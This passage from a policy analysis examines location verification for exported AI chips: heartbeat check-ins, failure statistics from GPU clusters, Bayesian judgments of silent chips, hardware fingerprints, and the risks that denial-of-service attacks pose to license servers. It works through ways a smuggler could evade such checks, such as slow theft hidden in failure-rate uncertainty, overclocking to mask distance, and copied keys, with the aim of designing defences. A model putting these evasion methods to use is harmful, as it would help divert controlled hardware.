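China's reaction in 2025 showed how easily this suspicion arises. Nvidia made the H20, a weaker AI chip, so that it could keep selling to Chinese data centers under American export rules. After Washington lifted its restrictions on the H20, China's Cyberspace Administration summoned Nvidia to explain whether the chip had a backdoor, as PC Gamer recounts. The regulator cited unnamed American AI experts who had supposedly revealed that Nvidia's chips could track their location and shut down remotely, according to a news report quoted in Schneier (2025), *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*. The agency also demanded documents about the alleged backdoor, according to CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips*. Nvidia denied the accusation, and Reber's statement followed.

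No American law required tracking or shutdown at the time. Transformer reports that the proposed legislation seems to have fueled the Chinese concerns. If so, a bill that had not passed was enough to cause Nvidia trouble in one of its most important markets. The regulator may also have had commercial motives, since Beijing wants Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips and a security scare would encourage them to.

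Chinese demand continued despite the dispute. In January 2026, Reuters reported that Beijing had allowed three of the country's largest technology companies to buy Nvidia's H200, a more powerful chip. A caption in the Washington Examiner calls this a shift in position. Beijing was trying to balance its need for computing against its support for domestic chipmakers. ChinaTechNews' *Nvidia Faces China AI Crisis as $3 Billion Pipeline Draws US Scrutiny* (2026) describes a later Reuters review of more than 150 Chinese procurement notices, contracts and other documents, covering projects worth over 23 billion yuan ($3.2 billion). Many of the projects relied on restricted Nvidia chips such as the H100 and H200, though some were only plans. The buyers included local governments and universities.

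This is some evidence that Chinese customers will put up with a good deal of official suspicion to get better chips. But Nvidia insisted throughout that its chips had no shutdown function, so we can't tell from this episode whether China would buy chips that openly needed American licenses. It is also a poor guide to how Malaysia or the Gulf states would respond, since they have no domestic chip industry comparable to China's and would find it harder to refuse American chips.

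### Costs that fall on honest owners

In *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage* (2025), Hoefer, a lobbyist who works on AI policy, argues that responsible companies would pay for unproven tracking systems and spend time reporting false alarms, while smugglers would continue to operate through intermediaries and complicated financing. Hoefer would prefer that the government vet customers, supervise resellers and monitor cloud computing more closely.

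The equipment itself should be cheap. Transformer cites an IAPS estimate that pings would need 100 to 500 new landmark servers at about $25,000 each per year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. That is well above Brass and Aarne's figure for a simple system, but even $12.5 million would buy only about 330 chips at the Russian price. A demonstration on H100s used servers rented from Google, so the verifier might not need new ones.

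Staff time and delays would probably be a bigger burden on honest owners. In the invented example of 200 sites with silent chips, 190 were innocent, and someone at each would have to find out why the chips had stopped checking in and satisfy an investigator. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) quotes Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at the American reseller International Computer Concepts, on a similar burden. His honest customers in Malaysia had already passed background checks, and the export-license rules of November 2026 added a new layer of compliance. He worried that Washington was "vilifying an entire region", but he also said that his company would gladly adopt Nvidia's tracking software if promising to use it helped get sales approved. For customers like his, a heartbeat could replace some of the paperwork, though the regulator may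 require both.

Hoefer's claim that smugglers would adapt is harder to answer. He writes that they could route pings through other networks or disable them. Rerouting doesn't help against a timed reply, and a chip that stops answering goes on the list of silent chips. But Erich Grunewald of IAPS told Transformer that smuggling usually involves a shell company or distributor in a third country, such as Malaysia, and that the shell companies relabel the chips, ship them to China and then disappear. An investigator following up a missing heartbeat might therefore find that the company no longer exists.

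Even so, early discovery would be useful. A smuggler who buys in several batches needs the first batch to look normal until the last one has shipped. If the chips had to report within, say, two weeks of delivery, the seller could hold back the next order until they did, though this wouldn't hinder a smuggler who bought everything at once.

The Megaspeed case gives some support to Hoefer's alternatives. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Huang told senators on December 3 that Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025 after inspecting its data centers. The inspectors had the impression that Megaspeed did not want them to look in some of the boxes, which they noticed on site without any signal from the chips. However, Nvidia had already sold Megaspeed a large number of chips by then, so any earlier vetting had not prevented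 those sales.

#### A map for attackers

Hoefer also warns that a tracking system would create new security risks, including a digital record of where sensitive facilities are. Pings alone reveal little, since knowing that a chip is within 400 km of Singapore would not help anyone find the building it is in. The chip registry is more dangerous because it holds declared addresses, though a regulator that relied entirely on human inspectors would need a similar list. The software that answers the pings is a separate risk because it runs on every server, so a flaw could let an attacker into all of them. Customers can at least examine Nvidia's version, which is open source. An owner with a very sensitive site could still reasonably refuse to run it and ask for inspections instead.

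### Whether tracking is feasible

In July 2025, the Semiconductor Industry Association and other trade groups asked the House Foreign Affairs Committee to reconsider the "burdensome" tracking requirements and first fully review their technical feasibility. By March 2026, the association was calling the mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". The trade groups also wanted the technology validated globally before any mandate took effect. CAIS Action Fund calls this a Catch-22, since nobody can test a system at that scale without deploying it. A regulator could avoid the problem by starting with one country or one generation of chips and publishing how many compliant chips failed the check.

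Another objection was that an early version of the bill allowed 180 days, while major changes to a chip's design typically take two to three years. But pings may not require a new design. James Petrie told Transformer that, according to Nvidia's documentation, the processors already contain the key that location checks would use, and IAPS estimated the work could take as little as six months. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown* relays a report that Alphabet tracks its own AI chips across its data centers in a similar way, to guard against theft. Alphabet owns both the chips and the buildings, though, so its system doesn't have to withstand a dishonest operator.

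Foster's account of his private talks is the most direct challenge to the industry's position. In an interview published on November 12, 2026, he told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives said "yeah, of course we can do this" when technical safeguards came up. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the article, they never put anything in writing, and Foster did not ask why Nvidia wasn't already using such tools voluntarily. The account comes from one lawmaker who is promoting a bill. It also concerns tracking, so it is not evidence of whether Nvidia could build a license system that resists tampering.

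Nvidia's later actions make the account easier to believe. When it announced Fleet Intelligence in December 2025, it confirmed that the software could indicate which country a chip was in but would not say whether it could help prevent smuggling. When MIT Technology Review asked again in October 2026, Nvidia avoided the question and replied that governments and the media had found only insignificant diversion, "a drop in the bucket" compared with the computing power China already had. On November 30, Nvidia presented the same software, now compulsory for overseas cloud companies, as a way to combat smuggling. Three days later, Huang, who had said in 2025 that there was no evidence of any diversion, told the Senate Banking Committee that he regretfully believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China, and that the company had developed and deployed Fleet Intelligence to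 help detect and prevent it.

The software judges location from data about the server and from communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). This is close to what the Chip Security Act would accept as a ping-based check. The requirement also means that Nvidia's opposition is now narrower than the title of its 2025 statement suggests. For overseas cloud companies, monitoring will no longer be the optional, user-controlled tool that Reber defended. Nvidia can still consistently object to a hardware shutdown mechanism, but it would struggle to maintain that location checks are infeasible.

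However, a company that sells the chips is an awkward choice of verifier, because it may have to stop supplying any customer it reports. Petrie's reason for not letting manufacturers decide on licenses applies here too. Nvidia says it will continue to visit customers' sites, but if BIS received reports of missed check-ins directly, it would not have to rely on Nvidia to decide which of its own customers looked suspicious.

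## How often silence is innocent, and when a steady signal misleads

How much a missed check-in proves depends on how often chips miss check-ins for innocent reasons. If this almost never happened, a missed check-in would be strong evidence of theft, and an automatic shutdown would rarely affect an innocent owner. If it happens very often, the verifier will have more false alarms than it can investigate. Operators of large clusters have published enough about their breakdowns to allow a rough estimate of the rate.

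### Why no timer can be certain

Computer scientists faced this problem decades before anyone proposed tracking AI chips. When many computers work together, each needs to know which of the others have crashed, but it can observe only whether their messages arrive. Chandra and Toueg's 1996 paper, *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems*, analyzes networks with no upper limit on how long a message may take or how slowly a machine may run. In such a network, no wait is long enough to be sure that a silent machine has crashed. Even after an hour of silence, its message may arrive a minute later.

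Chandra and Toueg proposed accepting that a failure detector will make mistakes and specifying which ones are tolerable. Completeness requires the detector to eventually suspect every crashed machine, while accuracy limits how often it suspects working ones. A detector could be complete by suspecting every machine or accurate by suspecting none, but neither would be useful. A verifier makes the same tradeoff when it sets a grace period. With a shorter period, it detects theft sooner but suspects more honest owners.

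Their example of a practical detector is very close to a heartbeat:

1. Each machine regularly sends the others a message to show that it is running.
2. If a machine's message does not arrive before a timer runs out, the others add it to their lists of suspects.
3. If the message arrives late, they take the machine off their lists and give it a longer timer in future.

In many real networks the timers eventually become long enough for the false suspicions to die down. But this method is designed for machines that break down, and an owner who wanted a longer grace period could exploit it by sending a series of late replies, each with a plausible excuse, until the timer was long enough to cover a theft. A verifier that adjusts its timers to each site's record should therefore set a maximum length for them.

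Chandra and Toueg also required that a working machine be able to carry on correctly even if all the others believed it had crashed. An earlier system called Isis instead forced any suspected machine to crash, so its detector never appeared to be wrong. A list of silent chips leaves a wrongly suspected chip running, as Chandra and Toueg required, while an expiring license acts much like Isis, because it stops an honest chip whose renewal does not arrive.

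### What the breakdown records show

The most widely quoted record comes from Meta's training of its largest Llama 3 language model. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the job ran on 16,384 H100s and stopped 466 times in 54 days. Meta had planned 47 of those interruptions. It attributed 148 of the other 419 to faulty chips and 72 to the high-speed memory packaged with them.

Those two causes add up to 220 interruptions. The chips ran for a combined 16,384 × 54 ÷ 365 ≈ 2,424 years, so the yearly rate was 220 ÷ 2,424 ≈ 9%. Tom's Hardware's *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short* gives the same figure. Meta's table lists faulty chips as 30.1% of the unplanned interruptions, but 148 out of 419 is 35.3%. The counts add up to 419, while the percentages add up to only about 95%, so the counts are probably right. If the percentage were right, the yearly rate would be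 about 8%.

Meta's newer figures are lower. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day in a recurring job on about 32,000 chips, compared with 3.8 calculated from the Llama 3 log. The chips and their memory caused about 32% of the newer interruptions, or a yearly rate of about 3% per chip at eight chips to a server. Another category, faults in devices attached to the server's internal data connection, includes some chip problems. Counting that whole category would raise the rate to about 5%.

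The failure rate also seems to depend on the size of the job. The same paper puts failures in a 100,000-chip cluster at one every 18 minutes, or 80 a day, whereas a daily rate of 2.3 per 1,000 servers would mean only about 29 a day.

Other operators' figures differ even more. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites IBM's report of hardware failure rates between 2% and 5% a month, with many of the faults needing repair by the vendor. *DumpsterCluster* (2026) reports that only one of 128 second-hand Nvidia V100s, an older model, needed replacing in a year of use. Goedecke's *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years* cites Titan, an American supercomputer that ran from 2012 to 2019. More than 95% of its best-cooled chips survived their first three years, so fewer than 2% failed per year on average.

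| Record | What it counts | Approximate yearly rate |
|---|---|---|
| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | Interruptions from faulty chips or their memory | 9% |
| Salpekar and colleagues | Interruptions from faulty chips or their memory | 3% |
| IBM, as cited in *ReviveMoE* | Hardware failures | 24–60% |
| *DumpsterCluster* | Chips replaced | 0.8% |
| Titan, as cited by Goedecke | Failures among the best-cooled chips | Under 2% |

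Much of the spread comes from counting different things. Meta counted interruptions to a training job, and a job can crash even if the chip that caused the crash still works. *Leto* (2026) cites a study of 256 chips in which restarting the training program fixed 73% of failures. A chip that recovers this way might not miss a single check-in, so 9% is a high estimate of how many chips fail permanently in a year.

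But a healthy chip can also fall silent when something around it fails, such as the ordinary processor that relays its replies. In the second-hand cluster, the eight hardware failures that needed new parts included five ordinary processors and two network cards, and any of those seven failures could have silenced working AI chips. *From Noisy Telemetry to Actionable Warnings* (2026) reports that, of the repair tickets from a ByteDance cluster of more than 1,000 chips, 41% concerned hardware, 13% the building or its environment, and 46% software.

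### Silences that end, and chips that are meant to be silent

*Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the servers containing the 1,168 chips it studied in Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois, were available 99.5% of the time over two and a half years. In a fleet of a million similar chips, about 5,000 would be down at any moment, as many as in the imagined theft. But which chips were down would change from one day to the next as technicians fixed some servers and others broke, whereas stolen chips would all stay missing.

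The verifier can therefore identify many silences as innocent by waiting. One of Delta's recoveries took 23 hours because the operators had to let other jobs on the server finish before restarting it. A three-day grace period would have avoided the false alarm that a one-hour period would have raised. Replacing hardware takes longer. *Nonuniform-Tensor-Parallelism* (2025), which simulates failures in large clusters, assumes three to five days and notes that parts in high demand may take more. A one-week grace period would cover most such repairs. If technicians had removed a chip for good, it would stay silent, but the other seven in the server would return.

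Owners also take healthy chips offline on purpose. *TrainMover* (2024) lists driver and firmware updates, urgent security fixes, and changes to manage power or heat. These outages are easy to handle if the owner announces them.

Spare chips are harder to monitor because their silence is normal. *LLM360 K2* (2025) describes training an open-source language model on 60 servers, with four more kept in reserve. Cui and colleagues estimate that large jobs would need 5% to 20% extra capacity to cover failures, which would mean 50,000 to 200,000 spares for a fleet of a million chips. A spare that is installed and switched on can answer a challenge, but one in a box has no heartbeat to lose when someone takes it. Owners could keep their spares powered, or inspectors could seal the boxes and check a sample.

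Retired chips can still work, and those that do matter far more to a verifier than the same number of broken ones. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) explains that a data center with limited electricity may replace chips that still run well because newer ones earn several times as much from the same power. How soon this happens is in dispute. Tom's Hardware reported an unnamed Google architect's estimate of one to three years, but Goedecke traces that claim to an anonymous social media account. He also notes that Amazon's cloud chief said in February 2026 that the company had never retired a server with A100s, a model that Nvidia began making in 2020. Retirement may silence a whole hall of chips at once.

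### A theft of ten chips a day

If 9% of a fleet of a million chips fail for good each year, an average of about 247 fail each day (1,000,000 × 0.09 ÷ 365). If the chips fail independently, the ordinary daily variation (the standard deviation) is about the square root of that number, or 16. On most days, between about 215 and 280 chips should fail.

A sudden loss of 5,000 chips would be obvious, even though real failure rates vary more than the square root would imply. *Nonuniform-Tensor-Parallelism* cites one cluster of 16,000 chips whose failure rate varied sevenfold over time. Seven times 247 is about 1,700, or about a third of the 5,000 stolen chips.

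A patient thief would take 10 chips a day. On any one day, 257 silent chips instead of 247 would be within ordinary variation. If the verifier knew the failure rate exactly, it could add up the daily counts until the excess became obvious. After 22 days, the thief would have taken 220 chips, about three times the ordinary variation of 74 over that period.

In practice, the verifier won't know the failure rate exactly. Suppose it knows that the rate is within one percentage point of 9%. One point is 10,000 chips a year, or 27 a day, so the thief's 10 a day fit inside that margin. Waiting longer doesn't help, because after a year the verifier still can't tell a 9% failure rate plus theft from a 9.4% failure rate with no theft. The thief would have all 5,000 chips in about 16 months, or in about six months by using the whole margin.

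Even knowing the rate to within one point would be hard. Meta's two records differ by about six points, or 160 chips a day in a fleet this size. The rate also changes as operators gain experience and new models arrive. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026) reports that Meta's training-failure rate on a new AMD chip fell by more than half from its peak as engineers solved early problems. *HardwareDx* (Wen, Markowitz and colleagues, 2026) reports that automated diagnosis cut downtime by 18.3% on Google's servers with graphics processors, the type of AI chip that Nvidia makes. After improvements like these, a verifier relying on last year's figures would expect too many silent chips and might overlook a theft that made up the difference.

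Comparing failure rates across sites helps a little. If all 10 chips a day came from one building with 100,000 chips, its apparent failure rate would rise from 9% to nearly 13%. A careful thief would spread the losses across many buildings, but a smuggler who controls only one building could not.

#### Asking to see the broken chips

The verifier doesn't need to estimate the failure rate if owners have to produce the chips they report as broken. An honest owner can produce all of them, but the thief can produce only 247 of the 257 they report each day.

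Inspectors don't need to examine every reported failure. The missing chips make up 10 ÷ 257 ≈ 3.9% of them, so if inspectors pick at random from a month's list, 76 checks give a 95% chance of asking for at least one chip that the owner can't produce. If a thief took only one chip a day, inspectors would need about 740 checks, out of roughly 7,400 reported failures, for the same chance. They need to know whether the honest failure rate is 3% or 9% only to decide how many checks to make.

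The requirement works best when broken chips count as working until an inspector has dealt with them, as in the MIRI draft treaty. Inspectors also have to confirm that each dead chip is the one on the list. A chip with damaged memory may still be able to sign a nonce, but one that won't start can't, and a label is easy to copy. An owner might present the same dead chip several times under different serial numbers. To prevent this, inspectors could destroy or permanently mark each chip after counting it. The manufacturer could help when owners return broken chips for repair, because it would have its own record of what arrived.

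The rule would require honest owners to store and track about 90,000 dead chips a year across the fleet, but this would be a much smaller burden than trying to prove that an unusual number of failures was bad luck.

### One chip, one rack, one site

How suspicious a silence is depends on what else could have caused it and how common those causes are. Bayes' rule makes this exact:

P(theft | silence) = P(silence | theft) × P(theft) ÷ P(silence)

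The left side is the probability of a theft, given that the verifier observed the silence. If every theft causes a silence, this probability is the number of silences due to theft divided by the number of silences from all causes. The thefts in the following examples are invented.

If thieves take one chip a day from the fleet of a million, 248 chips go silent each day and one of them is stolen. The chance that any particular one of them is stolen is 1 in 248, or 0.4%, which is too low for a verifier to justify accusing its owner.

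Suppose a whole rack of 32 chips falls silent at once. Thirty-two unrelated breakdowns at the same moment are practically impossible, so the silence must have a shared cause, such as a failed switch. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites Alibaba's finding that 0.051% of the switches that connect its racks suffer a critical error or crash each month. The million chips would fill 31,250 racks, so about 16 racks a month would lose their switch. If technicians fixed all but two of these within the grace period and thieves took one rack every two months, an average of 2.5 racks would become overdue each month, and 0.5 of them, or 20%, would be stolen. Alibaba connects each server to two switches so that one failure doesn't cut it off. Where operators do this, racks that haven't been stolen fall silent less often, so a silent rack is more likely to have been stolen.

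Innocent causes can also silence a whole site. Delta had eight system-wide outages in 855 days, none of them caused by the AI chips. Three came from network trouble, two from the file system, two from maintenance and one from a tornado that disturbed the power supply. Suppose that each month in normal times, an accident has a 1 in 1,000 chance of silencing a particular site for longer than the grace period, and the host government has a 1 in 100,000 chance of seizing it. A silence that long would then have about a 1% chance of being due to a seizure.

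In a political crisis, the verifier might put the chance of a seizure at 1 in 100. Power cuts and damaged cables would also make accidents more likely, so suppose the chance of an accident rises to 1 in 200. The same silence would then have a 67% chance of being caused by a seizure.

| What stays silent past the grace period | Innocent cases | Thefts or seizures | Chance that it is a theft or seizure |
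|---|---|---|---|
| One chip | 247 a day | 1 a day | 0.4% |
| A rack of 32 chips | 2 a month | 1 every two months | 20% |
| A site in normal times | 1 in 1,000 per month | 1 in 100,000 per month | 1% |
| The same site in a crisis | 1 in 200 per month | 1 in 100 per month | 67% |

The figures for a crisis are the least reliable, because there are few past cases to learn from and fear may distort people's estimates. If fighting had damaged the power grid and the chance of an innocent outage were 1 in 20, the probability that the silence was not innocent would fall from 67% to 17%. Someone might also block the signals to provoke an accusation. Two governments could reasonably reach opposite conclusions about the same silent site. They would do better to agree beforehand on what the host must do after a silence, such as admit an inspector within a day, than to argue afterwards about what the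 silence probably means.

*When GPUs Fail Quietly* (2026) describes one server that lost contact with a chip three times in ten months and another that did so twice in about a month. If a server with such a history loses contact with a chip again, the most likely explanation is a fault. But a thief with access to the repair records would choose that server to steal from, so its owner should still have to present the chip for inspection.

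### What fishing boats reveal about deliberate silence

Nobody has a large set of real cases in which owners hid AI chips by silencing them, but ships offer a partial substitute. Many carry a transponder for the automatic identification system (AIS), which broadcasts their position so that other ships can avoid them. A crew can switch it off, and from a distance this looks much like poor reception.

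Welch, Clavelle and colleagues (2022), in *Hot spots of unseen fishing vessels*, set out to tell the two apart. They started with 3.7 billion AIS messages from fishing vessels between 2017 and 2019 and narrowed down the gaps as follows:

1. They excluded waters within 50 nautical miles of shore, where crowded signals interfere with one another and ships pass from land-based receivers to satellites.
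2. They mapped how many messages satellites normally received per vessel in each area and kept only areas with more than 10 a day.
3. They ignored gaps shorter than 12 hours, because the number of satellites overhead varies a lot over shorter periods.
4. They counted a gap as deliberate only if the ship's signal had been coming through well beforehand, with at least 14 positions in the previous 12 hours.

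This left 55,368 suspected cases, which hid between 3% and 6% of the fleet's activity in those waters. More than 40% of the vessels there had at least one.

The researchers checked their method against labeled examples from another satellite company. When it flagged a gap as deliberate, it was right 86% of the time, and it wrongly flagged 3.7% of the innocent gaps. Because they chose the method mainly to avoid false accusations, it missed many deliberate gaps. Their published scores imply that it found only about half of them.

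The scores also imply that about a third of the gaps in the test were deliberate. If only 1% had been, only about 11% of the flags from a method with the same error rates would have been correct, instead of 86%, because innocent gaps would have far outnumbered deliberate ones. The same would happen with chips if theft were rare, so a verifier can't expect a detector's success rate in a trial full of staged thefts to hold for a fleet of mostly honest owners.

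Even deliberate silence was often innocent. Tuna boats went silent near pirates, and trawlers seemed to be hiding good fishing grounds from competitors. American trawlers produced a hot spot of silence off Alaska, in one of the world's most closely managed fisheries, while the authorities could still follow them through a separate tracking system that crews may not legally disable. Other vessels seemed to be hiding illegal activity. The Oyang 77 switched off its transponder nine times near Argentine waters before the coast guard caught it and the authorities charged it with illegal fishing there. The owner of a data center might also have innocent reasons to stop its heartbeats, such as fear of an attack or a wish to keep rivals from knowing when its chips were running. Such motives would be less likely if heartbeats were compulsory, especially if only the verifier received them.

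The method carries over well to chips. A verifier could measure how reliably each site's replies normally arrive, ignore gaps too short to mean much, and give most weight to a chip that falls silent right after a long run of good replies. It would also have some advantages over the researchers, because data centers don't move, they have wired connections, and an inspector can visit afterwards to find out what happened. Over time, those visits would provide the labeled examples needed to test the method. Repair tickets like ByteDance's could supply more, though they would come from the chips' owners.

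### When the replies keep coming

Besides wrongly suspecting honest chips that fall silent, a verifier can wrongly trust a signal because it is steady. If a device with a copied key answered in place of the real chip, statistics on silent chips would not help, because no chip would appear silent.

Tee and Happel's proposed hardware fingerprints are a partial answer. Each Nvidia chip contains many processing units, and the fingerprinting program makes them race to increase a shared counter. Tiny manufacturing differences affect which unit finishes first, so the finishing order over many rounds forms a fingerprint.

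A single fingerprint would be as easy to replay as a recorded heartbeat. The program therefore takes a random number, called a seed, that changes which parts of each unit compete and how long they wait, so every seed gives a different fingerprint on the same chip. Before a chip is sold, the verifier would record its fingerprints for many seeds. Later it would send one of those seeds, compare the result with its records, and time the reply to limit how far away the chip could be.

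Tee and Happel rented 24 H200s from a cloud provider and ran the program 10 times on each chip with each of two seeds, for a total of 480 runs. They used eight of the 10 runs as the record and tried to identify the chips from the other two. One run was enough to pick the right chip 98.8% of the time. Taking the better match from two runs gave 100%, although with so small a sample the true figure could be as low as 98.5%. At that 1.5% error rate, daily checks of a million chips would fail to match 15,000 honest chips a day, about 60 times as many as would fall silent from permanent failures. A real system would only have to confirm that a chip matched its own record, not identify it among a million, but nobody has tested that on a large scale.

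The run time is a bigger problem, because each run takes about 2.9 seconds and location checks depend on milliseconds. If an owner made the program run 1% faster, for instance by raising the chip's clock speed, they would save 29 milliseconds. At 100 km per millisecond of round-trip time, that would hide a move of up to 2,900 km, enough to take a chip from Johor to Shenzhen. Timing an ordinary signed ping separately would not solve this, because a nearby device with a copied key could answer the ping while the distant chip produced the fingerprint.

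Recording the fingerprints would also take the factory almost 12 hours per chip, because one fresh seed a day for five years means 1,825 seeds, each run eight times as in the test. Weekly checks would cut this to less than two hours. For chips that Nvidia has already sold, someone would have to collect the fingerprints at the owner's site and make sure they came from the right chip.

Tee and Happel acknowledge that they don't yet know whether fingerprints survive transport, restarts and changes in temperature. If fingerprints drift with age, the verifier will stop recognizing honest chips. An attacker might also learn to simulate a chip well enough to pass its check, and only repeated attempts by skilled testers could rule that out. Tee and Happel suggest developing several fingerprinting programs and keeping some in reserve, so that an owner who had defeated the known ones could not be sure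 of passing the next check. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) proposes a related method that identifies a chip without using the manufacturer's key.

For now, fingerprints could supplement a key but not replace it. They would be most useful during inspections, where the chip is in front of the inspector and a saving of 29 milliseconds makes no difference. They could reveal a substitute chip holding a copied key.

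Even a perfect fingerprint would show only that the right chip was in the right place, not what it was doing or for whom. O'Gara and colleagues treat proving a chip's location, what it is computing and which other chips it is connected to as separate problems, each with its own mechanisms. A heartbeat also doesn't show that a chip is working correctly. Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions from invalid numbers or silent calculation errors to seven servers, and some of the investigations took days.

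Breakdowns give the verifier one way to spot copied keys. A site with 100,000 real chips should lose about 750 a month at a 9% yearly failure rate, and still about 65 at the second-hand cluster's 0.8% rate. If the verifier keeps receiving replies from every key at the site month after month, they are probably not all coming from AI chips. An owner could disguise this by stopping replies from some of the copied keys from time to time, but would then have to produce the broken chips.

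## What happens when the signal is blocked by an attack or a cut network

Working chips can lose contact with the verifier if someone attacks it or breaks the connection. Chips that send heartbeats keep running, but the verifier can't monitor them and may face thousands of alarms at once. Chips that need licenses stop when they use up their allowance, and any hospital or public service that depends on them loses access to them.

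| What blocks the signal | With heartbeats | With expiring licenses |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider floods the verifier's servers | Every chip seems to go silent at once | Chips everywhere stop if the flood outlasts their licenses |
| A cable or cloud service fails | All the chips at the affected sites go silent | Those chips stop unless renewals arrive by another route |
| The host government cuts its own network | The verifier can't tell a blackout from a seizure | The government's chips stop, and so do those of innocent companies |
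| The license issuer refuses to renew, or can't | Nothing changes | Every chip that depends on the issuer stops |

A chip gets no reply whether a flood, a digger, a government or a thief has cut it off. It can't distinguish between these causes, so its designer has to choose one response for all of them.

### Why browsers stopped waiting for an answer

Browser makers have faced the same choice for years. A website proves its identity with a certificate, a signed statement that links the site's name to a public key. If someone steals the site's private key, the issuer can revoke the certificate before it expires, and a browser can check with the issuer's server whether it has been revoked.

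In ImperialViolet's *No, don't enable revocation checking* (2014), Adam Langley, an engineer who worked on Google's Chrome browser, explained why a browser has no good option when it can't reach the issuer to check whether a certificate has been revoked. If browsers rejected the certificate (failed closed), ordinary network faults would block honest websites, and an attacker could take down many sites by flooding one issuer. If browsers accept it (fail open), the check is useless against most attackers, because someone who can impersonate a website can usually also block the browser's request to the issuer. Langley had earlier compared such a check to "a seat-belt that snaps when you crash" (ImperialViolet, 2012). Browsers failed open anyway, and Chrome dropped most of these checks.

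A thief who holds a chip can cut its network connection, so a license wouldn't stop the thief if the chip kept running whenever it couldn't reach the issuer. A missed heartbeat doesn't stop the chip either, but it is more useful than the browser's check because the verifier records the missing signal and can send someone to investigate, while the browser just ignores a missing answer.

Langley suggested issuing certificates that last only days, so that a stolen key soon becomes useless without anyone having to revoke the certificate. The industry has been moving in that direction. According to *Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans*, the free certificate service Let's Encrypt still issues most certificates for 90 days, but it will lower its maximum to 45 days by February 2028, ahead of an industry limit of 47 days in 2029. ISRG, the nonprofit that runs the service, also offers certificates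 that last 160 hours, partly because revocation is unreliable, according to its *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available*.

The lesson for chips is to require a recent permission instead of a live answer. A website with a six-day certificate can keep working through a short failure at its issuer, and so could a chip with a license of similar length, such as the 6.8-day firmware license in Petrie's example. However, Help Net Security's *Let's Encrypt rolls out 6-day and IP-based certificates* reports that these certificates are optional and suit sites that have fully automated their renewals. Every owner of a licensed chip would have to renew on a similar schedule.

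How early the owner renews also matters. Suppose a chip can hold up to seven days' allowance. A chip that renews every day has at least six days left when an outage begins, while one that waits until the seventh day may have only an hour. A thief who kept the power on could get up to seven days either way by stealing the chip just after a renewal, so early renewal helps honest owners much more than thieves. Early renewal suits Petrie's hardware design better than the firmware version, in which each license may burn one of a small number of fuses.

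### Flooding the verifier's servers

Most denial-of-service attacks use thousands of hijacked devices to flood a server with more traffic than it can handle. IAPS's memo on location checks argues that spreading many landmark servers across different providers and regions would make it prohibitively expensive to flood them all. It adds that most such attacks last only hours, so the verifier can repeat the checks later. O'Gara and colleagues also recommended having many landmarks, but they listed how to defend them against flooding as an open research question.

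Recent data support the claim about duration. According to Cloudflare (2026), whose network protects more than a fifth of the web, 96% of the 18.2 million network-layer attacks it blocked in the third quarter of 2026 ended within 10 minutes. Most of these were probably cheap, rented attacks, and a state or smuggling ring hiding a theft would pay for a longer one. But even the quarter's longest sustained attack by Mirai, a widespread family of malware, lasted 49.7 hours, so a three-day grace period would have covered it with less than a day to spare. A one-day grace period would be risky, because Cloudflare warns in its report on the first half of the year that the after-effects of even a short attack can take hours or days to clear up.

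The claim about cost is weaker. The largest attack in Cloudflare's *2025 Q4 DDoS threat report* reached 31.4 terabits per second. Cloudflare estimates that 100 gigabits per second can knock most unprotected data centers offline, so that attack could have hit 314 of them at once. IAPS estimated that a landmark network would need 100 to 500 new servers. If each were in a different unprotected data center, an attack that size could have disabled well over half of even the largest version.

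Attacks that size are rare. Only 251 of those 18.2 million exceeded one terabit per second. A large protection service can also absorb them, since Cloudflare alone has 500 terabits per second of capacity, about 16 times the record. But such a service may route traffic through its own network, and the IAPS memo favors landmarks with direct connections because detours distort the timing. The verifier could have chips send their heartbeats to separate, well-protected servers, while the landmarks postpone the timed location checks until the flood is over.

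#### Ubisoft's locked-out players

Flooding a licensing server can do more direct harm, as happened to the game company Ubisoft in 2010. Its new PC games needed a constant internet connection and halted if they lost it. According to Shacknews' *Ubisoft DRM Issues Leave Games Temporarily Unplayable for Some (Updated)*, an attack on the servers that authorized players locked some of them out for roughly seven hours, and a second attack soon followed. GamesRadar's *Ubisoft servers still under attack* relays the complaint that people with pirated copies were unaffected, though Ubisoft maintained that nobody had made a working pirated copy.

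Ubisoft said, in a statement quoted in The Escapist's *Ubisoft Blames DRM Outage on “Server Attack”*, that players who already had a session open could carry on, while some of those trying to start one got an error. Chip licensing schemes should therefore plan for restarts. Petrie's hardware design sets a chip's allowance to zero whenever it loses power, so a chip that restarted while the issuer's servers were flooded with traffic could not resume work, however recently it had renewed its allowance. An attacker could wait for a power cut and flood the servers just as a whole region's chips were trying to start again.

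A guarded device at the data center could give each restarted chip a day's allowance and keep a record for the verifier. The device would need its own signing key, and thieves who knew about the device would try to steal it along with the chips. The designer could make the device erase its key if someone moved it or opened its case.

### When a cable or a cloud service fails

Accidents cause many outages too. Cloudflare tracked more than 180 internet disruptions worldwide in 2025, ranging from brief local faults to complete outages lasting several days (HSToday, *Cloudflare Reports Fewer Global Government Internet Shutdowns, Ongoing Disruptions in Late 2025*, 2026). *Natural disasters and government interference* (Ohlsen, 2026) describes several disruptions from the second quarter of 2026. A reported fiber cut near Saint Lucia took one of the island's largest internet providers offline for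 about 20 hours. A power cut in Tanzania sharply reduced traffic for at least five hours, and a typhoon cut Guam's traffic by as much as 80% over two days. A three-day grace period would have covered all three, provided the data centers' connections came back as quickly as the public internet did.

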